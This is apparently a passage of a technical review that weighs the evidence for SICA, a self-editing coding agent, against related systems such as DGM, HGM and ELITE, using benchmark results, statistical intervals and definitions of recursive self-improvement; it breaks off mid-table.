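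Many of its tools resemble SICA's. They include an editor that warns the model when it can't find the text to replace, and a search tool that skips irrelevant folders and shows the code around each match. Others suit only one problem. For a library catalogue project, the agent wrote a program that displays records in a specialised format, to read the test data. Such a tool would earn little credit under SICA's selection rule, because it would help with only one task in the round.

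Across the full set of 500 tasks, Live-SWE-agent scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher than mini-SWE-agent with each of four base models. Its best score was 77.4%, with Gemini 3 Pro. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, having the agent write tools raised the average cost per task from $0.56 to $0.68. Unlike SICA, Live-SWE-agent had no earlier search to pay for.

In a smaller test on 50 tasks, the score with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 62% to 76%, a gain almost three times as large as on the full benchmark. This is a good reason for caution about any gain measured on 50 tasks, including SICA's, although chance variation of that size could not explain all of SICA's 36-point rise.

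How well Live-SWE-agent's method works also depends on the model. With the small GPT-5-Nano, the score fell from 44% to 14% on those 50 tasks, because the model misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. Zelikman and colleagues had seen a similar difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

The tools that Live-SWE-agent writes seem to be about as good as tools written by people, but not clearly better. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent scored slightly below Anthropic's two-tool scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it scored 45.8%, against 43.6% for SWE-agent, a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines with tools built by people. That 2.2-point difference on 731 tasks could easily be chance.

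Xia and colleagues also compared their agent, Live-SWE-agent, with SICA on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Live-SWE-agent scored 65% and SICA 50%, but they took SICA's score from an earlier study instead of running SICA themselves. The gap is nine tasks, and a simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 32 points, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method of self-editing is better.

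### SWE-bench Verified today

By July 2026, the benchmark had almost no room left for higher scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 96.0%, averaged over five trials, which means the model failed an average of 20 of the 500 tasks.

That score is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's review of the benchmark. The reviewers judged that about 82 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If Claude Opus 5 failed only 20 tasks, it must have passed at least 62 of those 82.

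Memorisation is one likely reason. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A strong model could also guess some of the missing requirements from the project's conventions, so not every pass on a faulty task is evidence of memorisation.

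This contamination weakens comparisons between old and new models more than comparisons between scaffolds, because Claude Opus 5 may have seen much more of the benchmark than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. But memorization doesn't explain all of the newer models' progress. On SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination, Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2%, compared with Live-SWE-agent's 45.8% the year before.

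Developers have begun to drop the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on SWE-bench Pro and the multilingual and multimodal versions, but none on SWE-bench Verified.

Repeating SICA's main run with a current model would therefore require different tasks. A self-improving agent that started with a good scaffold and Claude Opus 5 could gain at most 4 points on SWE-bench Verified, less than the noise in a single score on 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, it could gain up to about 21 points.

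## What other groups found

No other group seems to have repeated SICA's main run and published the gains. Roesner and Kohno (2026) ran SICA's released code almost unmodified in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, but theirs was a security study that did not set out to measure how much the agent improves. The closest work to a replication is a comparison of selection rules, in which SICA's rule did slightly worse than two others.

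### SICA's rule on another agent

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing which version to edit next. Under SICA's rule, the version with the best score so far writes the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) picks at random, but favours versions that score well and have few successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), the group's own system, chooses a version based on the results of all its descendants.

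All three searches began with DGM's starting agent, a simple loop with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. GPT-5 wrote the edits, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. Each search was limited to 800 attempts of up to one hour each. A second comparison used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and replaced the GPT-5 models with two Qwen models.

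| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks solved (of 60) | Polyglot | Tasks solved (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 24 | 20.3% | 12 |
| Best under SICA's rule | 50.0% | 30 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Best under DGM's rule | 53.3% | 32 | 27.1% | 16 |
| Best under HGM's rule | 56.7% | 34 | 30.5% | 18 |

The Polyglot task counts are worked out from the percentages, which fit a set of 59 tasks.

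These gaps are too small to rank the rules. Treating the scores as independent samples of 60 tasks gives a 95% interval of about −11 to 24 points for HGM's lead over SICA's rule on SWE-bench. Even the 10-point gain under SICA's rule has an interval of about −8 to 28 points. A paired comparison might narrow these intervals, but it could not measure how much results vary from one search to another. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report no repeated searches or error bars for this comparison.

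SICA's rule also had less chance to improve on SWE-bench than its rivals, which used the whole budget. After 360 attempts, the agent began to hit errors because its text had become too long for the model, and it never got past them. SICA's rule scores every version on all 60 tasks, so 360 attempts are enough for only about six versions. On Polyglot, SICA's rule didn't have this problem but still finished last, one task behind DGM.

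The comparison tests SICA's rule but not its code, because it uses DGM's starting agent, which has no sub-agents, no overseer and none of SICA's tools for studying the archive. The score was the share of tasks solved, so cost and speed did not affect the choice of editor.

The missing parts may explain the errors. The test gave the editing agent access to the entire search history, as SICA does, but in SICA a sub-agent reads the archive and passes on one suggestion, which keeps the main agent's text short. DGM's agent has to fit whatever it reads into a single record. The original SICA completed 15 rounds, so the failure probably came more from combining the rule with DGM's agent than from the rule itself.

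DGM's agent gained 10 points under SICA's rule, compared with 36 in SICA's own main run. One would expect a smaller gain if much of SICA's gain came from repairing a weak agent under a tight time limit, because DGM's agent started at 40% and had 12 times as long for each task. The models also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

### Do good scorers have good successors?

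SICA's rule assumes that the version that solves the most tasks is also the best one to edit. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this by looking back over each finished search. For every version, they took the highest score that any of its descendants reached:

best descendant score = highest value of (tasks solved ÷ tasks attempted) among all later versions that descend from it

They left the version's own score out of its descendants' scores so that it wouldn't be partly compared with itself. Then they calculated the correlation between the version's score and its descendants' best score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together exactly, and 0 would mean that a version's score is no guide to how well its descendants do.

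For SICA's rule, the correlation was 0.444 on SWE-bench and 0.274 on Polyglot. Squaring these figures shows that a version's own score accounts for about 20% of the variation on SWE-bench and 8% on Polyglot. A high score was a good sign, but most of the differences between families had other causes.

HGM's rule pools the results of a version and its successors. Suppose version A solves 24 of 60 tasks and its two successors solve 30 and 31, while version B solves 32 and its successors solve 22 and 24. SICA would keep editing B, which has the highest single score. HGM would more often edit A or one of its successors, because together they have solved 85 of 180 tasks, while B and its successors have solved 78. Pooling also reduces noise, since each estimate uses more attempts.

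When versions were weighted by their number of attempts, HGM's estimate had correlations of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Without the weights, the correlations were 0.512 and 0.873. HGM's advantage on SWE-bench is therefore large with weighting and small without it.

The SWE-bench correlation for SICA's rule is based on very little data. The search scored about six versions before it got stuck, and the last of them had no descendants. Even if there were six independent data points, a 95% interval around the correlation of 0.444 would run from about −0.57 to 0.92. The points aren't independent, because a version and its parent often share the same best descendant.

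SICA's rule also never selects a low-scoring version for editing, so there is no data on how well that version's descendants would have performed. Leaving out one end of the range of scores usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The figures give reason to doubt the rule's assumption, but they don't show how often the rule picks the wrong version.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its weaker variants

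The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is the system most similar to SICA, and its main experiment used the same base model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran DGM for 80 rounds over about two weeks and report that its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

DGM's starting agent could only view or replace whole files. Over the run, DGM gave itself tools for viewing a range of lines and replacing a particular piece of text, much like the tools SICA wrote. SICA also began with clumsy file editing, and both projects finished at about 50%. Since the projects were separate, their similar results make it less likely that SICA's improvement was a fluke.

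DGM also found some improvements that don't appear in SICA's log. Later versions of DGM's agent made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. SICA's utility formula would have penalised the extra time and cost, while DGM's selection rule depends only on accuracy and the number of successors. DGM's longer run may also have helped it find these improvements.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three restricted variants:

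| Variant | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy: always edit the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The variant without an archive made almost no progress, because each bad edit became the starting point for the next. SICA avoids this by returning to its best version.

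The greedy variant is the closest to SICA's rule, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a replication of SICA's approach in their setting. It nearly doubled the starting score but finished 10 points behind the full system. It may have fallen short because it passes over versions that score lower than their parents. Two ancestors of DGM's best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, did so. A greedy search would not have edited either one at that point, and would have missed the versions that descended from them.

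SICA's rule did worse than DGM's in both tests, but by only 3 points in the HGM comparison. The length of the search may explain the smaller gap. A greedy rule can do well while easy improvements remain and get stuck later, and it had far more time to get stuck in DGM's 80 rounds than in a search with 800 attempts. SICA's own run lasted 15 rounds, so a more exploratory rule might not have helped it much. Both groups were also testing SICA's rule against one of their own.

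The fixed-editor variant, in which the starting agent makes every edit, tests whether it matters that the agent edits itself. It fell short of the full system by about as much as the greedy variant did, and its gains came early and then tapered off. Of the 80 new versions in each run, 41 (51.3%) could still carry out basic code editing in the full system, compared with 26 (32.5%) in the fixed-editor variant.

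Better coding agents therefore seem to have broken their successors less often. The variant without an archive also reached only 32.5%, although its versions edited themselves. Its agents hardly improved at coding, so they may have remained poor at editing their own code.

It is hard to judge how much of this is luck. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeat runs for the variants. If the variants were equally stable, the gaps of 8 to 11 points would be real. However, a standard deviation from three runs is only a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

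### Self-editing without scores

Scoring accounted for nearly all of SICA's $7,000 cost. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* tests whether a search for better agents needs scoring. Its system, ELITE, never runs new versions of the agent on benchmark tasks during the search.

In each round, the agent reads its own code and proposes seven improvements. It implements each one separately from the same parent. Automatic checks discard any version that fails to compile, lacks a required function or changes files it should not touch. The model then reads the remaining versions, decides which changes work together and writes them into a single successor. The successor must pass stricter checks, including a short trial of the main program. If it fails, the parent stays in place.

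In one case, the combining step merged two fixes to the parent's shell tool. The tool did not report when a command had failed, and it ran out of time on very long output. One trial version fixed the reporting and another fixed the timeouts. In a small test, the combined version returned all 100,000 lines of output with the correct error code.

The main experiment used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ran each method three times. DGM and HGM used results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches, whereas ELITE's agents attempted those tasks only after its search ended. None of the searches used the other two benchmarks, which measured how well the resulting agents did on other tasks.

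| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Attempts used for scoring | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |

ELITE came within 3 points of the methods that scored their candidates, and the standard deviations on SWE-bench Pro were between 1.0 and 1.7 points. Those deviations look too small, since even an unchanged agent's score on 60 tasks usually varies more than that. With a Qwen model, ELITE fell slightly further behind. It started at 33.3% and reached 45.6%, compared with 50.0% for DGM and 48.3% for HGM.

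The experiment did not include SICA, but it suggests that most of the cost of SICA's main run was avoidable. The one edit in SICA's published log cost $6.42. At that price, making seven trial versions and one combined version in each of 15 rounds would cost about $770. Scoring only the first and last agents on about 200 tasks would add about $700. The total, about $1,500, is less than a quarter of the main run's cost.

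This conclusion calls for caution because almost any sensible edit improved the starting agent. In one run, six of the first seven trial versions scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, so any one of those six edits would have delivered most of the final gain. Scores don't help much in choosing between candidates when nearly all of them are good. They should matter more later in a search, when improvements are rarer.

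ELITE began with a better starting agent, which combined mini-SWE-agent, the small human-built scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5. The first accepted successor raised the score on SWE-bench Pro only from 71.7% to 73.3%, but the sixth reached 83.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 70% and the last agent 78%. This was one run, and the starting agent may still have had a handicap, since the older Claude Opus 5 solved 96% of the full SWE-bench Verified set in Anthropic's own tests.

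Without its automatic checks, ELITE averaged 59.4% over three runs, no better than the starting agent. SICA has no such checks, and a short trial before each scoring would be a small addition under any selection rule.

Another approach is to score each new version in stages. DGM first tries it on 10 tasks and continues only if it can still edit code. HGM decides after every attempt whether to test a version further, so it can drop one that keeps failing. On Polyglot, HGM needed 347 hours of processor time for its 800 attempts, compared with 572 under SICA's rule. *Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search* describes a method in which a language model ranks the proposed edits and only the most promising get a full test. With GPT-5 mini, this raised the score on part of SWE-bench Verified by over 11% for $25.

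Without any scoring, SICA's editor would have no logs to read. ELITE did well without logs of its evolved agents at work, although Shah and Kathrotia had found that a search stalled when the editor could not read such logs. Perhaps ELITE's newer models could spot the faults by reading the code.

Other evidence suggests that logs are useful. *Mendel Gödel Machine* extends HGM by letting the editor compare one agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. With the same number of attempts as HGM, it scored 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, against HGM's 73.3%, and 93.2% on Polyglot, against 77.9%. The cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs. SICA's editor can already make such comparisons because it has the whole archive.

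### How far the gains carry over

SICA measured its progress on the same tasks that guided its edits. Other groups have tested their improved agents on new tasks and usually found smaller gains than on the original ones.

HGM's largest search used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, excluding the 93 tasks that also appear in Verified. On the remaining 207 tasks, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. This gain is about two-thirds of the gain on Verified, but it amounts to 11 tasks, and a simple 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 15 percentage points. With the same model, SWE-agent, a scaffold built by people, scored 39.6%, solving one task fewer than HGM's agent.

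DGM's Polyglot run allows a similar check. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set of 225. If the agents did equally well on those 50 tasks both times, the score on the other 175 rose from about 14% to 29%. The gain on new tasks would then be about 14 points, roughly 60% of the 24-point gain on the search tasks.

If SICA's 36-point gain shrank in the same proportion, a little over 20 points would remain on new Python tasks. Two cases from other systems are weak evidence for this estimate, and SICA's edits might carry over better because they were general tools. But the estimate is probably more accurate than assuming the whole gain would last.

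Moving to a different benchmark is a harder test. In the ELITE experiments, DGM and HGM gained 27 and 28 points on SWE-bench Pro, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot changed by less than 1.5 points. The starting agent evidently had faults that mattered most on SWE-bench Pro, since ELITE also gained much more there than elsewhere, even though it used no tasks in its search. Fitting the search tasks therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. The gap of 8 to 10 points between ELITE and the other two on SWE-bench Verified is a better measure of overfitting.

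One ELITE variant suggests the same. In each round, it scored seven trial versions on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best instead of combining them. The resulting agent beat standard ELITE on SWE-bench Pro, with 91.7%, but did worse on the other two benchmarks. The variant had only one run, and each difference is a few tasks.

DGM's own transfer results were more encouraging, though uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2% and almost as high as the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

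How much the improvements helped also depended on the model. Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the SWE-bench agents without editing them further. It solved 19.0% of 200 tasks in the starting scaffold, no more than its predecessor, and 59.5% in the improved one, so the starting scaffold had been limiting both models. On Polyglot, where DGM had used o3-mini, the improved scaffold barely helped other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, rose from 32.0% to 33.3%.

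These results fit Yang and colleagues' finding that edited scaffolds help mainly by preventing a model's avoidable mistakes. In most of their settings, models also solved more held-out tasks with edited scaffolds than with either a minimal starting scaffold or mini-SWE-agent.

Changing the model itself might raise the limit. *Evo²* (2026) combines scaffold editing with changes to a model's weights, which is roughly the direction Robeyns and colleagues hoped research would take. Its best agent solved 48.3% of held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 41.0% for HGM.

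### Repeated runs

Darzi, Balija and He (2026) ran each method 12 times in each setting, so their paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, provides the best evidence of how much a search's results vary between runs. Their starting scaffold was just a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and tries once more. On Polyglot, they used 64 tasks to choose the final agent and a separate 145 to test it.

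With Claude Sonnet 4.5, HGM's rule raised the average score on the held-out tasks from 57.4% to 64.0%, a gain with a rough 95% interval of 4 to 10 points. With the older GPT-4o, the average rose from 22.0% to 25.7%, with a rough interval of 1 to 6 points. Self-editing therefore improved scores on new tasks, but by far less than the headline figures from single runs.

Individual runs varied widely. The standard deviation for Claude was 3.9 points, so a single run could easily have finished anywhere from 56% to 72%, showing anything from no progress to a gain of 14 points. SICA's gain is too large for this variation to explain, but a second run could have produced a very different gain.

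One of the other methods required Darzi and colleagues to collect 96 early edits and test them on 16 tasks. Simply keeping the best of these edits gave an average of 60.6% with Claude and achieved nearly half the improvement that HGM's rule did. SICA made only 15 edits, so using some of its budget to try more alternatives at the start might have worked better.

Repeated runs can also make an apparent gain disappear. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* retested two methods that store lessons from earlier tasks in an agent's memory. One of them, ReasoningBank, had raised an earlier agent's score on a set of website tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. With a newer model and a better scaffold, the agent scored about 55% without memory. Adding ReasoningBank raised the score by an average of only 1.5 points over three runs, which could be chance.

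Even that small gain depended on task order, which by default ran roughly from easy to hard. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the memory lowered the score by 4.5 points. Some stored lessons were plausible but useless, such as advice to use a programming interface when the agent could only use a browser. SICA attempts every task in every round, so task order cannot affect it in the same way.

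### Would more attempts have done as well?

A search like SICA's uses a lot of computing power, which could instead be used to try each task several times. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through shell commands. They used three recent models and a scaffold that was already well developed, and allowed each method five attempts per task.

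| Method | Model chooses the answer | Tests choose the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Editing the scaffold over five rounds | 67.4% | 69.7% |

The last figure is for a single attempt with the best edited scaffold. Scaffold editing solved 79.0% of tasks in at least one of its five rounds, still fewer than five separate attempts solved. The edited scaffolds also did not generalise much to held-out tasks. But in long games, where an agent has to learn unfamiliar rules, editing the scaffold for each game did better than repeated attempts.

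SICA's main run attempted each of its 50 SWE-bench tasks 16 times in total. If its starting agent had made 16 attempts at every task, it would surely have solved more than 17% of the tasks at least once, though a user without the hidden tests would have needed another way to identify the correct repairs. The SICA paper doesn't include this comparison, and the result is hard to guess because an agent that reaches the five-minute limit on every attempt gains little from trying again.

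Repeated attempts cost money on every new task, whereas SICA's improved scaffold can be reused at no extra cost. The $7,000 spent on the main run would buy about 3,700 extra attempts at the starting agent's average of $1.91 each. Someone with only a few hundred tasks could use that money to make ten or more extra attempts at each.

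## Does SICA meet the criteria for recursive self-improvement?

Robeyns and colleagues call SICA "fully self-improving" because the agent that does the tasks also edits its own code. Most definitions of recursive self-improvement also require the edits to make the system better at improving itself, but nobody has measured whether SICA's edits do this.

### The main definitions

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines, which could design better ones in turn. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea is about a feedback process in technology, which need not be a single program rewriting its own code. A laboratory whose AI systems help people build the next generation could also fit this description.

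The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later made the definition more precise. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his view that recursive self-improvement must expand a system's capacity to improve, not just raise its performance on tasks.

The strictest version of recursive self-improvement is mathematical. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with one part that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the known properties of its environment and the utility it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite later. Once the program has a proof, it can rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher,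 but it has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove.

SICA replaces Schmidhuber's proof with test scores. This makes the idea practical, since nobody can prove that a new editing tool will help a language model repair a Python project. But scores are noisy, so SICA can promote a version that was only lucky. Scores also cover only the tasks a version has just attempted, whereas the proof has to cover all future utility, including the effect of later rewrites. A change that lowers the score by two points today but leads to much better successors could pass Schmidhuber's test, but it would make a version less likely to become SICA's editor.

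Recent surveys fall between these positions. Ren and colleagues consider an agent self-improving if it uses signals from its own work to make lasting changes to its weights or scaffold, which SICA clearly does. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reserve "recursive" for systems that also improve their improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. They list SICA among systems that produce successively stronger agents, and put verified gains in the improver in a separate category. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also treats SICA as an agent that modifies itself, but notes that such systems may still use a fixed procedure to generate and evaluate their changes.

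### Seven criteria

These definitions combine several requirements that a system can meet separately.

| Criterion | Evidence from SICA | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The system edits the machinery that does the editing | Its tools, prompts and sub-agents are all open to change | Met |
| An edited version makes the next edit | Six edited versions probably took a turn as editor | Met |
| Edits make the system better at editing itself | Only task scores, which measure something else | Not tested |
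| Gains compound | One run, with no controlled comparison of editors | Not tested |
| People are not needed for goals, tests or ideas | SICA chose its edits, but people set the goals and tests | Partly met |
| The base model is within reach | The weights never change | Not met |
| Gains carry over to other work | No held-out tasks | Not tested |

### Editing the editor

SICA meets the first two criteria by design. For example, it added DiffSummarizer to its own code using an editing tool that it had almost certainly written in an earlier round.

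SICA controls only part of its own improvement process. People wrote the rule that picks the editor, and the script that runs the loop sits outside the agent's folder. SICA could have changed how it studies the archive and chooses an idea, because the sub-agents that do this are part of its code, but none of the 14 logged edits did so. The edits gave SICA better ways to carry out a change, while Robeyns and colleagues say that choosing what to change is a main difficulty.

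Two scales from robotics research would classify SICA differently because they use different criteria. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) separates the components a system uses to do tasks from those it uses only to improve itself. SICA's new file editor and symbol locator would count as task components, because it uses them on every benchmark. Without the scale's requirements for physical systems, SICA's main run would probably reach level 1 of 5, an improved agent tested on familiar tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) instead classifies systems by whether their own changes to an improvement component persist and govern later updates. SICA's changes to its editing tools do, which would put it at level 2 of 3. Level 3 requires verified gains in the improver.

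The second scale suits SICA better because the first separates doing tasks from improving the system, whereas SICA's central idea is to make them the same job.

### Is a better coder a better self-editor?

The case for calling SICA recursively self-improving depends on skill at benchmark tasks carrying over to self-editing. This is plausible because the two tasks are similar, and better coding agents seemed to break their successors less often in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments.

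Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, measured the two skills separately and found little connection between them. They had seven language models write scaffold updates for the same three task-solving models, then compared the gains. On each of three benchmarks, the gains from the best and worst update writers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, updates from the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one task, these two models wrote instructions with the same sequence of steps, and the solver succeeded with either set.

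This is a reason not to use task scores as a measure of self-editing, but it isn't conclusive for SICA. Lin and colleagues compared different models, whereas SICA keeps its models and changes the tools around them. In addition, the updates in their SWE-bench test were written instructions. SICA has to change a working program without breaking it, which probably depends more on coding skill.

SICA's own results don't show whether it gets better or worse at improving itself. On average, each version scored about 2.5 points higher on SWE-bench than the version that probably wrote it. The average gain was about 6 points in rounds 1 to 5, 2 points in rounds 6 to 10 and −1 point in rounds 11 to 15. This decline could be chance, because each group has only five edits and single gains ranged from −17 to 16 points.

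Even a real decline wouldn't mean the later editors were worse, because they were working on better code with fewer obvious faults left to fix. SICA also picks its editors partly for their high scores. Some of those scores were high by luck, so those editors' successors would tend to score lower even after a harmless edit.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether SICA became better at editing itself, a researcher would have to give the starting agent and the final agent the same code to improve, keep everything else identical, including the budget, and compare the resulting successors on held-out tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*.

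For SICA, versions 0 and 15 would each receive a fresh copy of version 0's code and the archive as it stood after the first scoring. Each would make one edit, and the researcher would repeat this many times from the same start. Version 15 must not be able to read its own source code or the later archive, because it could then copy its finished tools into the old agent and appear to be a better editor than it is. This should be fairly easy to set up, since SICA already edits files separate from the program it is running.

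The researcher should then repeat the test starting from version 15's code. Both editors might find the obvious weakness in version 0's code, its clumsy file editing, so a mature codebase would be a harder test of their judgement.

The number of repeats matters because the gain from a single edit varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 9 points in the main run. If successors' scores in the swap test had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 16 successors per editor would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between editors. Scoring all 32 successors on 50 new SWE-bench tasks would cost about $3,300 at the main run's average prices, less than half the cost of that run.

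A single edit is unlikely to make a 10-point difference when the average edit gained 2.5 points. A more sensitive test would let each editor work for five rounds, using 50 tasks to choose the best successor and another 50 to test it. Each repeat would cost about $600, so ten per editor would cost about $12,000 in total. Each editor would have to stay the same throughout, or the test would measure its successors' skill as well as its own.

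The closest experiment to this one on another system was inconclusive. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites another. During the main run, a human-designed agent made all the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then gave the rewriting job to an agent from that run and compared it with the human-designed agent in three 50-step runs each, all starting from the same code. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to show that it was faster. They say a conclusive test would be prohibitively expensive.

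Many other systems also lack this evidence. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, 26 of which claimed a better improvement procedure. Only four of those 26 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget.

### What compounding would look like

Robeyns and colleagues hope that gains will compound, with better coding skills helping SICA make later edits that bring further gains. To show this, a researcher would need swap tests at several points in the run, for example with versions 0, 5, 10 and 15 each improving the same starting code. If gains compounded, each later version would improve the code more than the one before, by a growing margin.

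A rising score curve can't show this. Chen and colleagues give two reasons, one of which is luck. Suppose a loop tests edits that make no difference at all, and their scores vary independently by chance. It will still find new best scores from time to time. The expected number for SICA's 15 edits is:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16 ≈ 2.4

By rough estimates of utility, SICA's run produced seven new best scores, some by tiny margins. That is well above the 2.4 expected from luck alone, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise. This is evidence that the agent improved, but it doesn't show that the agent got better at editing its own code.

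The other reason is that the editor and the code it edits change together. Chen and colleagues use an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver can raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally skilled. Conversely, a much better improver may show little gain if the system it works on is already close to its maximum score. In a single run, each editor works only on its own code, so a longer run would not separate the editor's skill from how easy its code is to improve.

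*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) shows that an improver can get better while progress slows. Starting from the same system with the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and an updated one added 7.2. The updated improver kept adding more over the following rounds, but its gain per round shrank to 1.4 points, while the original's shrank to 0.7.

For self-improvement to accelerate, each improvement has to increase the system's ability to improve by more than it increases the difficulty of the next step. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this balance as a threshold. For example, if an edit makes SICA 5% better at finding improvements but the next improvement is 10% harder to find, progress slows even though SICA is getting better.

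### People, the base model and other work

In the main run, SICA apparently chose and wrote its edits without help, but people decided what counted as success, picked the public benchmarks, set the time limit and fixed the number of rounds. Robeyns and colleagues expect future systems to run out of things to learn from a fixed set of tests, and suggest that agents could design new ones. They take the two benchmarks SICA made as a sign that it could do this. The benchmarks are weak evidence of independence, because people prompted SICA to make them and one had faulty data.

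*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) uses a definition that requires less independence. People can set the goals and the final tests, as long as nobody changes the agent or its improvement procedure during a run. SICA would probably meet this requirement. Complete independence isn't always desirable, because results are easier to trust when the agent doesn't control the final tests.

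SICA falls short most clearly because it cannot improve its base model, which supplies the ideas, writes the code and judges most of the work. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) shows how a fixed model can limit self-improvement. Zhou's system used one to rewrite both its scaffold and the strategy for rewriting that scaffold. The system gained 39 points on BabyAI, a game of moderate difficulty, but even with an editable strategy it gained nothing on NetHack, which was beyond the model's ability.

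SICA's second experiment doesn't show whether its gains carry over to other work. The run on maths and science questions began again from the starting agent, so it didn't test the coding agent that had reached 53%. Srikanth and colleagues did test this for AIDE², by trying agents from their main run on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing them. One was on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original tasks. The agents did better than their starting version on all four.

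### Hyperagents: measuring the improver

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what the SICA experiments did not. Their system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a fixed, human-written procedure to decide what an agent should change about itself. In the new system, the agent can edit this procedure. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

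Zhang and colleagues score a meta-agent with a measure called improvement@k. The meta-agent gets a starting task agent and may produce up to k new ones, while its own code stays the same. The measure is the gain in test score from the starting agent to the best new one, which they pick using separate validation tasks. The same measure could be used to compare an early version of SICA with a late one, with each acting as the meta-agent.

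Zhang and colleagues first ran their system on two jobs, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the resulting agents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems, and allowed 50 rounds. They moved the task agent and the meta-agent separately so they could tell which one was responsible for the benefit.

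| What the researchers moved to the new job | Median gain in test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
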